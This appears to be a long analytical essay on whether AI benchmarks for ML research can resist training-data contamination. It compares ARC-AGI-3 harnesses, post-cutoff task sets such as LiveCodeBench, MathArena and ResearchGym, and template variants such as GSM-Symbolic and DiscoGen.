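ARC Prize now reports scores from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for all models and lets them carry forward only the notes they choose to write. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own method of preserving reasoning and summarising long conversations. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. For this model, the choice of harness affected its score far more than the amount of reasoning did.

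### Adaptation or practice?

The high scores could mean that models have become good at learning unfamiliar games, or that companies trained them on huge numbers of games resembling ARC-AGI-3.

Several things support the first explanation. The private games were designed to differ from the public ones, and GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of them. In its notes, the model recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact notation it made up for the game. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 also translated tasks into algebra, and that ARC Prize attributes that model's lead to better reasoning. OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol shows that part of the earlier failure was due to lost memory, which could be fixed without practice on similar games. OpenAI also points to a user's demonstration of the model beating a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which was released after its training cutoff,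 though the game is a sequel and so not really unfamiliar.

But the companies also had plenty of opportunity to train models on similar games. The foundation had released three games in a preview in July 2025, and the 25 public ones were available from March. Games detect automatically when a player has won, so here too companies could generate new tasks, have a model attempt them and check the results. In its paper, the foundation describes training on synthetic lookalikes as a form of overfitting that it tries to discount on the official leaderboard. But it has no access to the training data, and its post on GPT-6 Astra does not discuss whether the model was trained this way. The model's notation doesn't rule this out either, because a model trained on thousands of grid games might well have learned to take good notes on them.

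The contest results make the second explanation more plausible. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. ARC Prize says the team's entry at the halfway stage was a small open-source language model that played by writing and running Python. Contest entries are built for the benchmark, so this score shows how much preparing for a benchmark can help even when its private games are unlike the public ones. On ARC-AGI-2, where the private and public tasks are alike, the winning score rose from 24% to 91.25% in a year. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports the 91.25% score.

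Both explanations are probably partly right. Even on the less flattering one, GPT-6 Astra did not remember the answers to these games. It would have acquired a general skill at small grid games, which the benchmark would still measure correctly. But the larger claim that the model learns quickly in any unfamiliar setting would be in doubt.

A training experiment could help tell the two apart. Researchers could train copies of a model with downloadable weights on different numbers of synthetic ARC-like games, then test each copy on the private games and on unfamiliar interactive tasks of other kinds. If only the ARC scores rose, the size of the rise would show how much practice on similar games can inflate them. This would provide the estimate of the effect's size that Chollet and colleagues lack, though it would not show what OpenAI or Anthropic did.

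The number of moves also gives some evidence of whether a model already knew the kind of game. A newcomer needs some moves to learn the controls and the goal, however well it reasons. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer moves per level than the median human, which could reflect better reasoning from the same evidence or familiarity with the kind of game. The foundation also estimates the fewest moves possible for someone who already knows the rules. If a model regularly came close to that minimum on levels that introduce a rule nobody could guess from the picture, prior knowledge would be the more likely explanation.

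Testing models on a new format is another check, but the harness can distort the results. Gemini 3 Pro reached 54% on ARC-AGI-2 with an added harness that repeatedly refined its answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. OpenAI's finding makes it hard to tell how much of the drop came from a failure to transfer skills to unfamiliar games and how much from a harness that discarded the model's reasoning. The same caution will apply to ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says the foundation hopes to launch in early 2027.

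### Most ML tasks share a workflow

Many ML benchmarks hide less than ARC does. In a Kaggle-style task, such as those in MLE-bench, the solver gets one batch of data with the correct answers and has to predict the answers for another. Hiding the second set of answers stops an agent from copying them, but competitors often publish methods that predict them well.

A model that has practised on public ML data sets would still have an advantage on a new private one, because a single recipe gets a decent result on a great many ML tasks. The solver loads and cleans the data, sets some aside for validation, trains a standard model, adjusts its settings and keeps what works. In ARC, by contrast, the rule that lets someone produce a puzzle's hidden grid applies only to that puzzle.

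An ML benchmark can't easily make its private tasks unlike its public ones, because a task that resembled no published ML would be a poor test of ML research. ARC's designers could invent any game mechanic they liked, since their games don't need to resemble real work.

Benchmark makers also cannot expect AI companies to avoid similar tasks in training, because a company that wants a model to do ML research will train it on ML research. The ARC loop works for ML research too, since a validation score shows whether an attempt succeeded. The 555 generated tasks described earlier were a small step towards this kind of training.

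The cost of compute gives a private task set some protection because it limits how much models can practise on similar tasks. A million training runs of five minutes each, the length used in Karpathy's set-up, would take about 83,000 GPU-hours. That is roughly 28 times what Epoch AI gave a model for one InnovationEval task, and a large company could afford it. A million day-long runs on one GPU each would take 24 million GPU-hours. Models are therefore likely to have practised much more on short experiments than on long ones, which is a reason to prefer long tasks for a private set.

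Some of ARC-AGI-3's methods would carry over easily to ML research benchmarks. A benchmark could publish a few demonstration tasks, keep most of the rest private, and not report scores on the public ones. It could also report each model's score with both a common harness and the developer's own. The choice of harness matters at least as much in ML research, where an agent that forgets why it rejected an idea may use hours of GPU time trying it again.

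Human calibration is harder to copy for ML tasks. The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 people in about 428 hours of play, whereas calibrating 110 private ML tasks at the rate of METR's expert baselines would take about 8,900 hours.

### A novelty test for ML tasks

ARC's program-length test could also help choose ML tasks, but not with the same threshold. Let L(A) and L(B) be the lengths of the shortest programs that solve tasks A and B, and let L(A,B) be the length of the shortest single program that solves both. The saving from combining them is

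saving = 1 − L(A,B) / (L(A) + L(B))

ARC's rule rejects a pair of tasks when the saving is at least 50%. A program that solves both tasks also solves each one separately, so it can't be shorter than the shortest solution to either. The saving can therefore never exceed 50%, and it reaches 50% only if one program solves both tasks and neither has a shorter solution. Taken literally, the rule rejects only tasks that are almost the same, though it may reject somewhat more in practice because real programs are rarely the shortest possible.

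In a made-up example, one ML task is to predict which customers will cancel a subscription and another is to predict which loans will default. Each solution has 200 lines, and 170 of them are the same code for cleaning data, training and validation. The solution to a third task, making a GPU program run faster, shares only 20 lines with the solution to the first.

| Pair of tasks | Two separate programs | One combined program | Saving |
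| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancelled subscriptions and loan defaults | 400 lines | 230 lines | 42.5% |
| Cancelled subscriptions and faster GPU program | 400 lines | 380 lines | 5% |

Both pairs would pass ARC's rule, although the tasks in the first pair are obviously alike. A threshold of, say, 25% would reject only the first pair.

The result also depends on what counts as part of the program. ML code calls large libraries, and if all three solutions used the same 20,000-line library and its lines counted, the savings would be 49.9% and 49.6%, so all ML tasks would look alike. It is therefore sensible not to count standard libraries.

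A harder problem is that the decisive idea in a research task may take only a few lines of code. For example, an image classifier and a speech recogniser might both fail to train because the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, is too high at the start. The solution to both is to begin with a low rate and raise it gradually. The complete programs have little in common, so the tasks would seem different, but an agent that had solved one would know what to try on the other.

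It would be better to compare only the changes that each solution makes to the starting code. If the same five-line fix works for both tasks, the saving is 50% and the test rejects the pair. To deal with the shared workflow in the subscriptions and loans example, the benchmark could similarly give the agent the 170 common lines and reward only improvements on the result they produce. The remaining 30 lines for each task have nothing in common, so the saving falls to zero, and practice with the standard recipe no longer earns points.

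Even then, the test can prove that two tasks are similar, by finding a short combined program, but not that they are different. Failing to find such a program may just mean nobody looked hard enough. Two ML tasks may also look different only because the people who wrote them happened to solve them differently.

Benchmark makers could check more directly by measuring whether solutions to the public tasks help an agent with the private ones. With 20 private tasks, they might run an agent on each task five times after showing it the solved public tasks and five times without showing it them. At eight hours a run, this would take 1,600 hours of agent time. A clear improvement would mean that the private set was too close to the public one. The check would still miss any help from tasks that an AI company had generated for its own training, because the benchmark makers would not have those tasks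 to show the agent.

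## Can new papers and competitions supply fresh tasks, as new contests do for LiveCodeBench?

A model can't have memorised a problem written after its training data ended. LiveCodeBench relies on this instead of secrecy. Its problems are public and anyone can rerun the test, but each problem is safe only for models whose training cutoff came before it. The benchmark therefore needs a steady supply of new problems.

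### How LiveCodeBench works

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses software to collect problems from the programming contest websites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. It stores each problem's text and contest date, along with tests and a correct solution where available. It leaves out problems with images. It also leaves out those with several correct outputs, because the grader can only compare a program's output with one expected output.

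The model reads the problem and a few examples, then writes a program that must pass every hidden test. Each problem has more than 18 tests on average. Where a website did not publish its tests, the team had GPT-4 Turbo write small programs that generate test inputs. Each model makes ten attempts at each problem, and its score is the share of correct programs.

To avoid contamination, the evaluator scores a model only on problems from contests held after its training cutoff, or after its release date if the developer has not published a cutoff. LiveCodeBench's original collection had 612 problems, from May 2023 to August 2024.

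The dates can also reveal contamination. DeepSeek released a coding model with 33 billion parameters in September 2023. Its base version solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and about 0% of those from September.

If harder problems in September had caused the drop, other models' scores should have fallen at the same time. GPT-4o's scores fell after November 2023, its own official cutoff, and GPT-4 Turbo's varied little from month to month. All the models' scores were fairly stable on AtCoder problems. The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek's training data included many LeetCode problems with their solutions. Each two-month period had only about 40 LeetCode problems, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain, but a drop from 60% to almost nothing is far too large to be noise.

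### LiveCodeBench is no longer live

By mid-2026, nobody had added problems to LiveCodeBench's main collection for over a year. systems-analysis.ru reports that on 10 July 2026 the latest release was still version 6, with 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives the model's training cutoff as January 2026, about nine months after the newest problem. EvalScope's *live code bench*, a guide to running the benchmark, explains how to select problems by date, but selecting only those after Claude Fable 5's cutoff would leave none.

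Models now solve most LiveCodeBench problems. Claude Fable 5.1 leads the leaderboard in Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench*, last updated on 1 September 2026, with 90.52%. The much cheaper and older GPT-5 Mini scores 86.61%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 82.60%, below GPT-5's 85.91%. Vals AI considers the benchmark saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

These scores don't show how much the models had memorised. GPT-5's training cutoff was 30 September 2024, so its training data could not have included the several hundred problems from the following months. A separate score on those problems would help, but Vals AI publishes only one score per model, for old and new problems combined.

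*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a harder successor to LiveCodeBench, uses problems from Codeforces and two leading student contests, the ICPC and the IOI. Medallists from such contests analyse the models' mistakes. The paper also promised continuous updates, which require ongoing work.

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) does the same for mathematics. It tested over 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions, usually within hours or days of each one. The benchmark was still adding contests in 2026, and *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, uses its 33 problems from that February's Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

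However, new problems do not stay difficult. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on the four 2025 contests that ask for a final answer. Balunovic and colleagues warned that models could saturate such contests as early as 2026, and that few competitions each year are hard enough to challenge the best models.

### When is a problem really new?

Testing a model only on problems published after its training cutoff depends on the developer giving the right cutoff, which outsiders can't check. Using only problems published after the model's release is safer, but it excludes some usable ones. For Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, it would exclude more than four months of problems that appeared after the training data ended. Even the release date is not completely safe, because a company can later update the model on its servers. Balunovic and colleagues consider this a minimal risk for MathArena, since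 companies need much longer than a few days to train on a new contest.

Contests also vary in difficulty. If a model does worse on this year's problems, it may have memorised last year's, or this year's may just be harder. Balunovic and colleagues use human results to distinguish memorisation from a change in difficulty. Suppose a model scores 60% on the 2025 contest, which is the cutoff for the top 5% of human contestants, and the 2024 cutoff was 65%. Without contamination, the model should score about 65% on the 2024 problems. If it scores 80%, the extra 15 points suggest contamination.

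They applied this method to the AIME, a well-known American school competition. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 problems than the human results predicted, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40 points higher. The gaps were much smaller for HMMT, perhaps because fewer websites discuss it. The method assumes that changes in difficulty affect people and models equally, which may not be true of a contest with unusually long calculations.

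A new contest can also contain old problems, which checking the contest date alone would miss. The team used an AI search tool and found similar problems online for eight of the 30 in AIME 2025 and one of the 30 in HMMT 2025. Most were easy problems that strong models would probably have solved anyway, so the team does not think they changed the overall results.

### Collecting the test after the models

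The organisers of the K Prize, a coding competition founded by Andy Konwinski, collect the test after entrants submit their systems, so the competition does not need a stated cutoff. Konwinski (2024), in *konwinski prize*, offered $1 million for the first open-source system to score above 90%. The tasks follow SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix problems that users have reported in public software projects.

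The first round of the K Prize closed in March 2025 with 616 teams, according to Konwinski (2025) in *K Prize round one closed; what's next*. The organisers then built the test from problems reported after the deadline. *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results* reports that the best entry solved 7.5% of them. The winner, Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, received $50,000, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*.

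The gap between 7.5% and the much higher scores on SWE-bench can't all be attributed to contamination, because the entries ran offline with limited computing power, which favours small models. A fairer check would be to run the same entries, under the same limits, on older SWE-bench problems. If they did much better on those, contamination would be a more plausible explanation.

The design rules out training on the test tasks without relying on developers' claims about their training data, but the results have to wait until enough new problems appear. Konwinski planned to announce the winners three months after the deadline, when the systems would be at least three months old. The organisers also need a frozen copy of each system, which is easy to get for an open model. If a model runs on a company's servers, they would have to trust the company not to change it in the meantime.

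### Turning new papers into tasks

ML papers seem a natural source of post-cutoff tasks because each has a date, a research problem and a published result. ResearchGym, the benchmark by Garikaparthi and colleagues, uses five papers selected for special presentation at major conferences in 2025. For each paper, the team kept the data, the scoring scripts and the earlier methods used for comparison, but removed the paper's own method. The agent must invent a method that beats the best earlier one.

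The five papers provide 39 sub-tasks, which usually apply the same problem to different data sets or settings. Each paper has one main sub-task. The GPT-5 agent had three runs per paper, each limited to 12 hours and $10 of model use. It beat the best earlier method on the main sub-task in only one of the 15 runs and completed 26.5% of all sub-tasks on average.

The successful run was on a task about explaining which parts of a time series influence a model's prediction. The agent beat the earlier method on only one of the two measures, scoring 0.589 against 0.448. The paper's own method, which was hidden from the agent, scored 0.463 on that measure. On the other measure, the agent scored 0.525, below the earlier method's 0.573. The agent is unlikely to have remembered the answer, because the paper appeared more than eight months after GPT-5's training cutoff and the agent's method differed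 from the paper's.

Two of the other papers first appeared online on 21 and 23 October 2024, only about three weeks after GPT-5's cutoff, although the conferences published them in 2025. If GPT-5's training data ran a month past the stated date, two of the five tasks could have been contaminated. This would hardly change the conclusion, since we would expect a leak to raise scores and the agent failed to beat the earlier method on either task.

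The team also tested Claude Opus 4.5, which may have seen the same five papers in training. Its training data runs up to August 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, and all five papers were online by that June. The model still averaged only 24% of the published results, largely because it produced no valid result on three of the five main sub-tasks. The team ran each task only once, but the low average shows that possible access to the papers was not enough to do well.

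*AIRS-Bench* is larger but relies less on new papers. Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026) built about 100 tasks for it and kept 20, taken from 17 papers. Each task specifies a problem, a data set and a measure of success. The agent gets no starting code and has to train its own model, which in most tasks predicts hidden labels. Agents beat the best published human result on four tasks and fell short on the other 16.

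Lupidi and colleagues describe the benchmark as uncontaminated, but its published results date from 2020 to 2025, so an agent's model may well have read about the winning method for some tasks. The 16 failures are still informative, because any such knowledge was not enough to match the published results. The four successes are harder to interpret without checking whether the agents' methods came from the papers.

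When a benchmark mixes older and newer papers, evaluators can score the two groups separately. This would suit ResearchCodeBench, which tests whether models can reproduce code from ML papers and which Garikaparthi and colleagues classify as possibly contaminated but open to updates. Each model would need its own dividing date, as in LiveCodeBench. FIRE-Bench makes a similar before-and-after comparison. A lower score on newer papers would be weaker evidence of memorisation than DeepSeek's fall on LeetCode. The newer code might simply be harder to write, and there are usually no human scores to correct for differences in difficulty.

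### New papers made of old ideas

A paper can appear after the training cutoff even though all its main ideas are older. *Prioritized Generative Replay*, one of the ResearchGym papers, is about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of system best known for producing images, to generate extra experience for the program to learn from. The method uses signals such as prediction errors and curiosity to steer the model towards experience the program is likely to learn most from.

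Researchers had published work on diffusion models, on replaying useful experience and on curiosity long before GPT-5's cutoff. The paper's contribution was to combine them in a way that worked. A model trained without the paper could therefore still have learned all the ideas it combined.

The GPT-5 agent was given a hint like those in the two tasks described earlier, and it wrote a plan that combined the right parts. But its diffusion model never produced any data, and the run reached less than 2% of the published result.

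Agents also tend to reuse familiar combinations of techniques. In more than 20 runs on ResearchGym's task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, every agent combined LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, with a penalty for changing parameters that mattered for earlier categories. The authors' hidden method also builds on LoRA.

The agents might have picked up this recipe in training or from the task itself. The starting code still contained LoRA because some earlier methods needed it, and Garikaparthi and colleagues knew this might steer the agents. Rerunning the task with different starting code would help show which influence was stronger.

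A model cannot have copied a paper published after its training cutoff. But if a high score is meant to show that the model can invent something, an expert still has to compare its solution with earlier work to judge how original it is.

### What contests have and papers lack

Programming contests provide new problems far faster than papers provide usable tasks. LiveCodeBench's 1,055 problems average about 45 a month. There are plenty of ML papers, but few make usable tasks. ResearchGym kept five of 1,387 candidates.

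Contest answers also get checked more than results in ML papers. Organisers prepare the tests, and thousands of participants then submit solutions, so a wrong answer is likely to attract complaints. Reviewers of an ML paper don't normally rerun its experiments, so Garikaparthi and colleagues had to put each hidden method back into the code and confirm that it roughly reproduced the published scores. Lupidi and colleagues checked each record against its paper and looked for better results elsewhere.

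Grading a contest program takes almost no time. EvalScope allows six seconds per test by default, so 18 tests take less than two minutes at most. An ML agent may need to train a model on a GPU for hours before there is anything to grade. The GPT-5 agent's 15 runs could have used up to 180 hours in total.

The biggest difference from contests may be that the difficulty of new ML tasks is harder to measure. Contest websites label problems by difficulty, and MathArena can compare one year's human scores with the next. An ML paper usually provides one human result, achieved by a team that may have worked on the problem for months. That result doesn't show how many other teams could have matched it in a day. If next year's agents do better on five new papers, the agents may have improved or the papers may be easier. Human experts could attempt each new task, as they did for RE-Bench, but the tasks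 might be out of date before enough people had tried them.

ML competitions are more like programming contests than papers are, because they have dates, hidden labels and scores from many human teams. MLRC-Bench already takes tasks from ML research competitions. But a competition usually provides only one or a few tasks, and it can take months. For example, Konwinski announced the K Prize in December 2024 and planned to name the first winners the following June. Entrants may also discuss their methods online while a competition is running, so to avoid contamination, a model's training data should end before the competition opened, not just before it closed.

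### How many tasks stay valid?

The number of valid tasks depends on how long the developer takes to release a model after its training cutoff, and how long benchmark makers take to turn a paper into a task. It can be estimated as

valid tasks = r × (g + w − p)

where r is the number of suitable papers per month, g is the number of months between the model's cutoff and its release, w is the number of months since the release, and p is the number of months needed to prepare a task. If the result is negative, there are no valid tasks yet.

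For Claude Fable 5, g is about 4.3 months, from the end of January to 9 June 2026. The table assumes two suitable papers a month. This is generous, since a year at that rate would produce more tasks than AIRS-Bench has. The first row shows contest problems for comparison, at 45 a month with no preparation time.

| Preparation time | Valid tasks on release day | Valid tasks three months later |
| --- | --- | --- |
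| None (contest problems) | about 190 | about 330 |
| One month | 7 | 13 |
| Three months | 3 | 9 |
| Six months | 0 | 3 |

With three months of preparation, a benchmark would have three valid tasks on the day Claude Fable 5 came out, too few to compare that model reliably with another. By September the benchmark would have nine, but Claude Fable 5.1 was already on Vals AI's leaderboard by then.

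The gap was longer for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, about ten months after its cutoff. The same assumptions therefore give about 14 valid tasks on release day. ResearchGym benefited from this gap, since all five of its papers appeared during it.

A task also expires for new models once their training data reaches the date of its paper. If every new model had the same gap g between cutoff and release, a task that took p months to prepare could test the newest models for g − p months. With Claude Fable 5's gap and three months of preparation, that is 1.3 months. With six months of preparation, the task would expire before it was ready.

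Training cutoffs move in jumps. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both had training data up to August 2025, while Opus 4.7's ran to January 2026. A task based on a paper from September 2025 would have been valid for the first two models but not for Opus 4.7. Researchers can still use the task to study the older models, but it no longer allows a fair comparison with the newest one.

Six months is a plausible preparation time. The newest paper in ResearchGym appeared on 9 June 2025, and the benchmark came out in 2026. Some of that time went into running experiments and writing, but preparing the tasks was also laborious. Parts of the hidden methods were scattered through shared code, settings and file names, and two people had to compare their edits to decide what to remove. The team tried using AI agents for this job, but they did it poorly. Today's stronger models may do better,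 though someone would still need to check that no clues remained.

Another way to save time is for authors to package the task while finishing the paper, since they already know which parts of their code contain the new method. A conference could collect these packages and release them to evaluators on the day each paper goes online. Preparation would then add almost no delay after publication, and with about five suitable papers a month, a model like Claude Fable 5 would have some 20 valid tasks on its release day.

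## Does changing the details of a known task work for ML experiments, as in GSM-Symbolic?

Changing the details of an old problem can produce any number of variants, whereas new papers and contests run out quickly. GSM-Symbolic does this with GSM8K, a public set of over 8,000 school word problems that became a standard test of basic mathematical reasoning. A model that has only memorised the published answers should fail when the numbers change.

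### A word problem with slots

In one GSM8K problem, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys. The tube must have held 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14 balls.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned this problem into a template by replacing its details with slots. Sophie can have any name from a list, and the nephew can be a cousin or a brother. The numbers of blocks, animals and rings (x, y and z) can each be anything from 5 to about 100. The template also sets ranges for the total and the answer, and requires the toys to add up. Software picks values that meet these conditions, and the answer follows by formula:

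answer = total − (x + y + z)

If there are 40 blocks, 25 animals and 35 rings, and the total is 220, the tube held 120 balls. Some templates need other conditions, such as a division leaving no remainder.

The original problem, in which Sophie's total is 62 and the answer is 14, doesn't fit its own template. The template's totals start at 100 and its answers at 85, so every variant has a larger total and answer than the original, and larger numbers turned out to matter.

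### The 2024 results

The team made templates from 100 problems, generated 50 variants of each and tested 25 models. They also made harder versions. In a problem about the price of a phone call, for instance, they added a second price cut after 25 minutes, and then a discount on bills above $10. In a further version, called GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that was meant to have no effect on the answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues report these scores, in per cent, for four of the models:

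| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers lowered the average score of 22 of the 25 models, usually by a few points. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. The large drops came from adding clauses, but they are weak evidence of memorisation because a problem with two more clauses is harder.

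Scores also varied between sets of variants. Gemma2-9b scored more than 12 points higher on its best set of 100 questions than on its worst, which is no more than chance would produce. If each answer had an independent 79.1% chance of being right, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, and the actual figure was 3.0. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply to a similar objection that someone who understood a problem would solve every version of it, so there should be almost no variation. That fairly describes an ideal solver, but a model that is merely careless would show the same variation as one that had memorised part of the test.

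### How much of the drop was real?

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models, all with downloadable weights. Their statistical method accounts for differences in difficulty among the 100 problems. Only eight models showed a significant change between the originals and the variants.

They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, as in Sophie's case. Once they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. For one small model, phi-2, the gap disappeared when it wrote Python code instead of doing the arithmetic itself. There were only two models, Gemma2-9b and Mathstral-7B, for which Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned in training.

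A change that isn't statistically significant may still be real, since a comparison with only 100 original problems can easily miss a drop of a few points. Although 22 of 25 models did worse, this isn't conclusive, because they all took the same test. If the variants had slightly harder arithmetic, all the scores would tend to fall together. The retest also included no recent models and none with 30 billion parameters or more.

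The results for irrelevant clauses have held up less well. In one GSM-NoOp problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and got 185.

A 2026 replication of GSM-NoOp tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original problems were never released, so Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new clauses that were meant to be irrelevant. Scores fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked the clauses and judged only 117 truly irrelevant. A typical rejected clause mentioned that an item had been on sale for a different price last month, which left some doubt about which price to use. With the 117 irrelevant clauses, scores fell by two points at most, which could be chance.

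Much of the original drop therefore probably came from clauses that a sensible reader might have taken into account. But the filter could have removed clauses that expose bad reasoning, because the AI model judging relevance may make the same error as the model being tested. Some of the original wrong answers were also clearly mistakes, such as leaving small kiwis out of a count of kiwis.

### Writing new problems instead

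*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same question without templates. It introduces GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8K. The new problems match the old ones in number of steps and size of answers, so larger numbers could not explain a drop in accuracy. People asked to pick out the one new problem among four old ones succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Another group solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes.

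The drop of up to 8% mentioned earlier affected only some models, and the strongest ones of the time showed little or none. Models that were more likely to reproduce the GSM8K test text tended to have larger drops, which suggests some memorisation. But even models with large drops could reason. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new problems and still solved more than half of them.

This is better evidence than GSM-Symbolic provides, because the two sets were carefully matched. Zhang and colleagues also point out that changing the numbers in old problems covers only a tiny part of the possible problems. A model that has learned the method for the problem about Sophie's toys can solve every variant of that problem and still fail on a new kind.

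New problems take more work, however. The writers produced 2,108 candidates, and about a third failed review because a second person got a different answer. A template needs this check only once, and then its variants take almost no extra work.

### Rewording public questions

A cheaper option is to have software reword existing questions. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of doing this on ten models and five benchmarks. They started with models that showed no sign of contamination, then deliberately trained them on the original questions. They used two measures:

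fidelity = share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after rewording

resistance = share of reworded questions on which the model gets the same result before and after training on the originals

A good method needs both fidelity to the original test and protection against contamination. Leaving the questions unchanged gives perfect fidelity but no protection, while replacing a maths test with a history test gives good protection but measures something else. The table shows results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after mild contamination.

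| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 |
| Six kinds of rewording combined | 0.686 | 0.901 |
| New questions about related facts | 0.655 | 0.971 |

Light rewording barely helped, and heavy rewording often changed what the question tested. One method turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong. On GSM8K, the best method raised contamination resistance only from 0.748 to 0.768.

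Sun and colleagues did not test templates with new numbers. These should work better against memorised answers, because the old answer is no longer correct. Their resistance measure also has a flaw that matters for ML. If training on the originals teaches a model some real mathematics, the model will solve more of the reworded questions, and resistance will fall just as if it had memorised the answers.

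### The same method with an ML experiment

Karpathy's task of training a small language model can be turned into a template in the same way:

*Train a language model with at most {size} million parameters on {text} for {minutes} minutes on one GPU. Get the lowest loss you can on held-out text.*

Suppose the original task is to train a 50-million-parameter model on children's stories for five minutes. A variant could be to train an 80-million-parameter model on encyclopedia articles for eight minutes. In any variant, the model must fit in the GPU's memory and there must be enough text to train on.

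The template has no formula for the answer, so someone has to retune a strong solution on each variant to find out what a good result is. If retuning takes 100 five-minute experiments, a set of 5,000 variants, the size of GSM-Symbolic, needs about 42,000 GPU-hours. With one-hour experiments, it needs 500,000. Running only the starting program on each variant would take about 420 GPU-hours at five minutes a run. That would show whether the agent improved on the starting program, but not whether the improvement was good, because 3% might be excellent on one text and poor on another.

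Cost is the smaller problem, since a benchmark could use far fewer variants. The bigger problem is that a good recipe should still work when the details change. For example, the trick of raising the learning rate gradually, described earlier, will probably help with both stories and encyclopedia articles. An agent that remembers it would get credit on every version of the ML task, whereas remembering "14" doesn't help on a new version of Sophie's problem. The agent's score would be the same as if it had worked the trick out for itself.

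Variants can still catch an agent that copies exact settings. The best learning rate for a model with 50 million parameters may be too high for one with 500 million, so an agent that reuses it without checking will do worse. But an agent that starts from the remembered value and tries a few others, as a competent researcher would, will do fine.

Rewording the task, as MLE-bench did with its contest descriptions, leaves the recipe just as useful. Adding irrelevant clauses is no better. If the task mentions that some images came from an older camera, a careful researcher would check whether the camera affected the results, even if the note was meant as padding.

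### A generator with billions of ML tasks

Templates for ML research already exist on a large scale. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoGen, which assembles tasks from a short list of settings, such as the research area, the parts of the code the agent must write, the data sets it can experiment on and the hidden data sets for the final test. In one task, the agent writes a loss function and a network for reinforcement learning. It experiments on a simulated walking robot and a simple video game, and the final test uses two environments it has never seen.

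For an area with m replaceable parts, d data sets and b versions of the underlying code, the number of tasks is usually

N = 6b · (2^m − 1) · (3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1)

The 6 is three ways of scoring multiplied by two kinds of starting code. The first bracket counts the ways to choose at least one part for the agent to write. The second counts the ways to assign the data sets to practice, the final test or neither, with at least one for practice and one for the final test. Image classification, with four parts, nine data sets and one version of the code, gives 1,679,400 tasks.

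The total is about 99 billion, but 98% of these tasks come from one area that happens to have 17 data sets. Most differ from many others only in which data sets they use, much as Sophie's problem differs when she has a cousin instead of a nephew. The number of variants is therefore a poor measure of how much new thinking they require.

Goldie and colleagues hide these data sets because a good algorithm should work on new data. Some agents wrote code that worked only for data of the size and shape they had practised on, and it failed in the final test. But a well-known algorithm that an agent remembers will usually work on new data too.

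Remembering standard algorithms would have helped the three models tested, since none did as well overall as the ordinary published methods that came with the code. All three were open models from 2025, well behind today's best, and many of their attempts didn't run.

Small changes to the settings also changed the difficulty. DeepSeek-v3.2 produced a working solution in 71.3% of attempts when it had to write one part of the code, and in 40.5% when it had to write every part. In a separate comparison, its success rate was 92.4% when it could start from existing versions of those parts and 75.4% when it started from empty files. If a benchmark maker removed the standard code to stop an agent from relying on it, the agent's score could drop this much even without contamination.

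Maths has the same problem. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) includes simple changes that leave the usual solution method intact and hard changes that break it, for example by removing a symmetry the method depends on. The hard versions test whether a model notices that the method no longer applies. But they often also need deeper mathematics, so a model may score lower either because it missed the change or because the maths is harder.

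### Changing the laws of nature

Some science benchmarks use simulators to avoid the work of finding reference results. The benchmark maker writes the law that the simulator uses to produce data, and so knows the right answer from the start. The maker can then change the law to see whether an agent follows the data or its memory.

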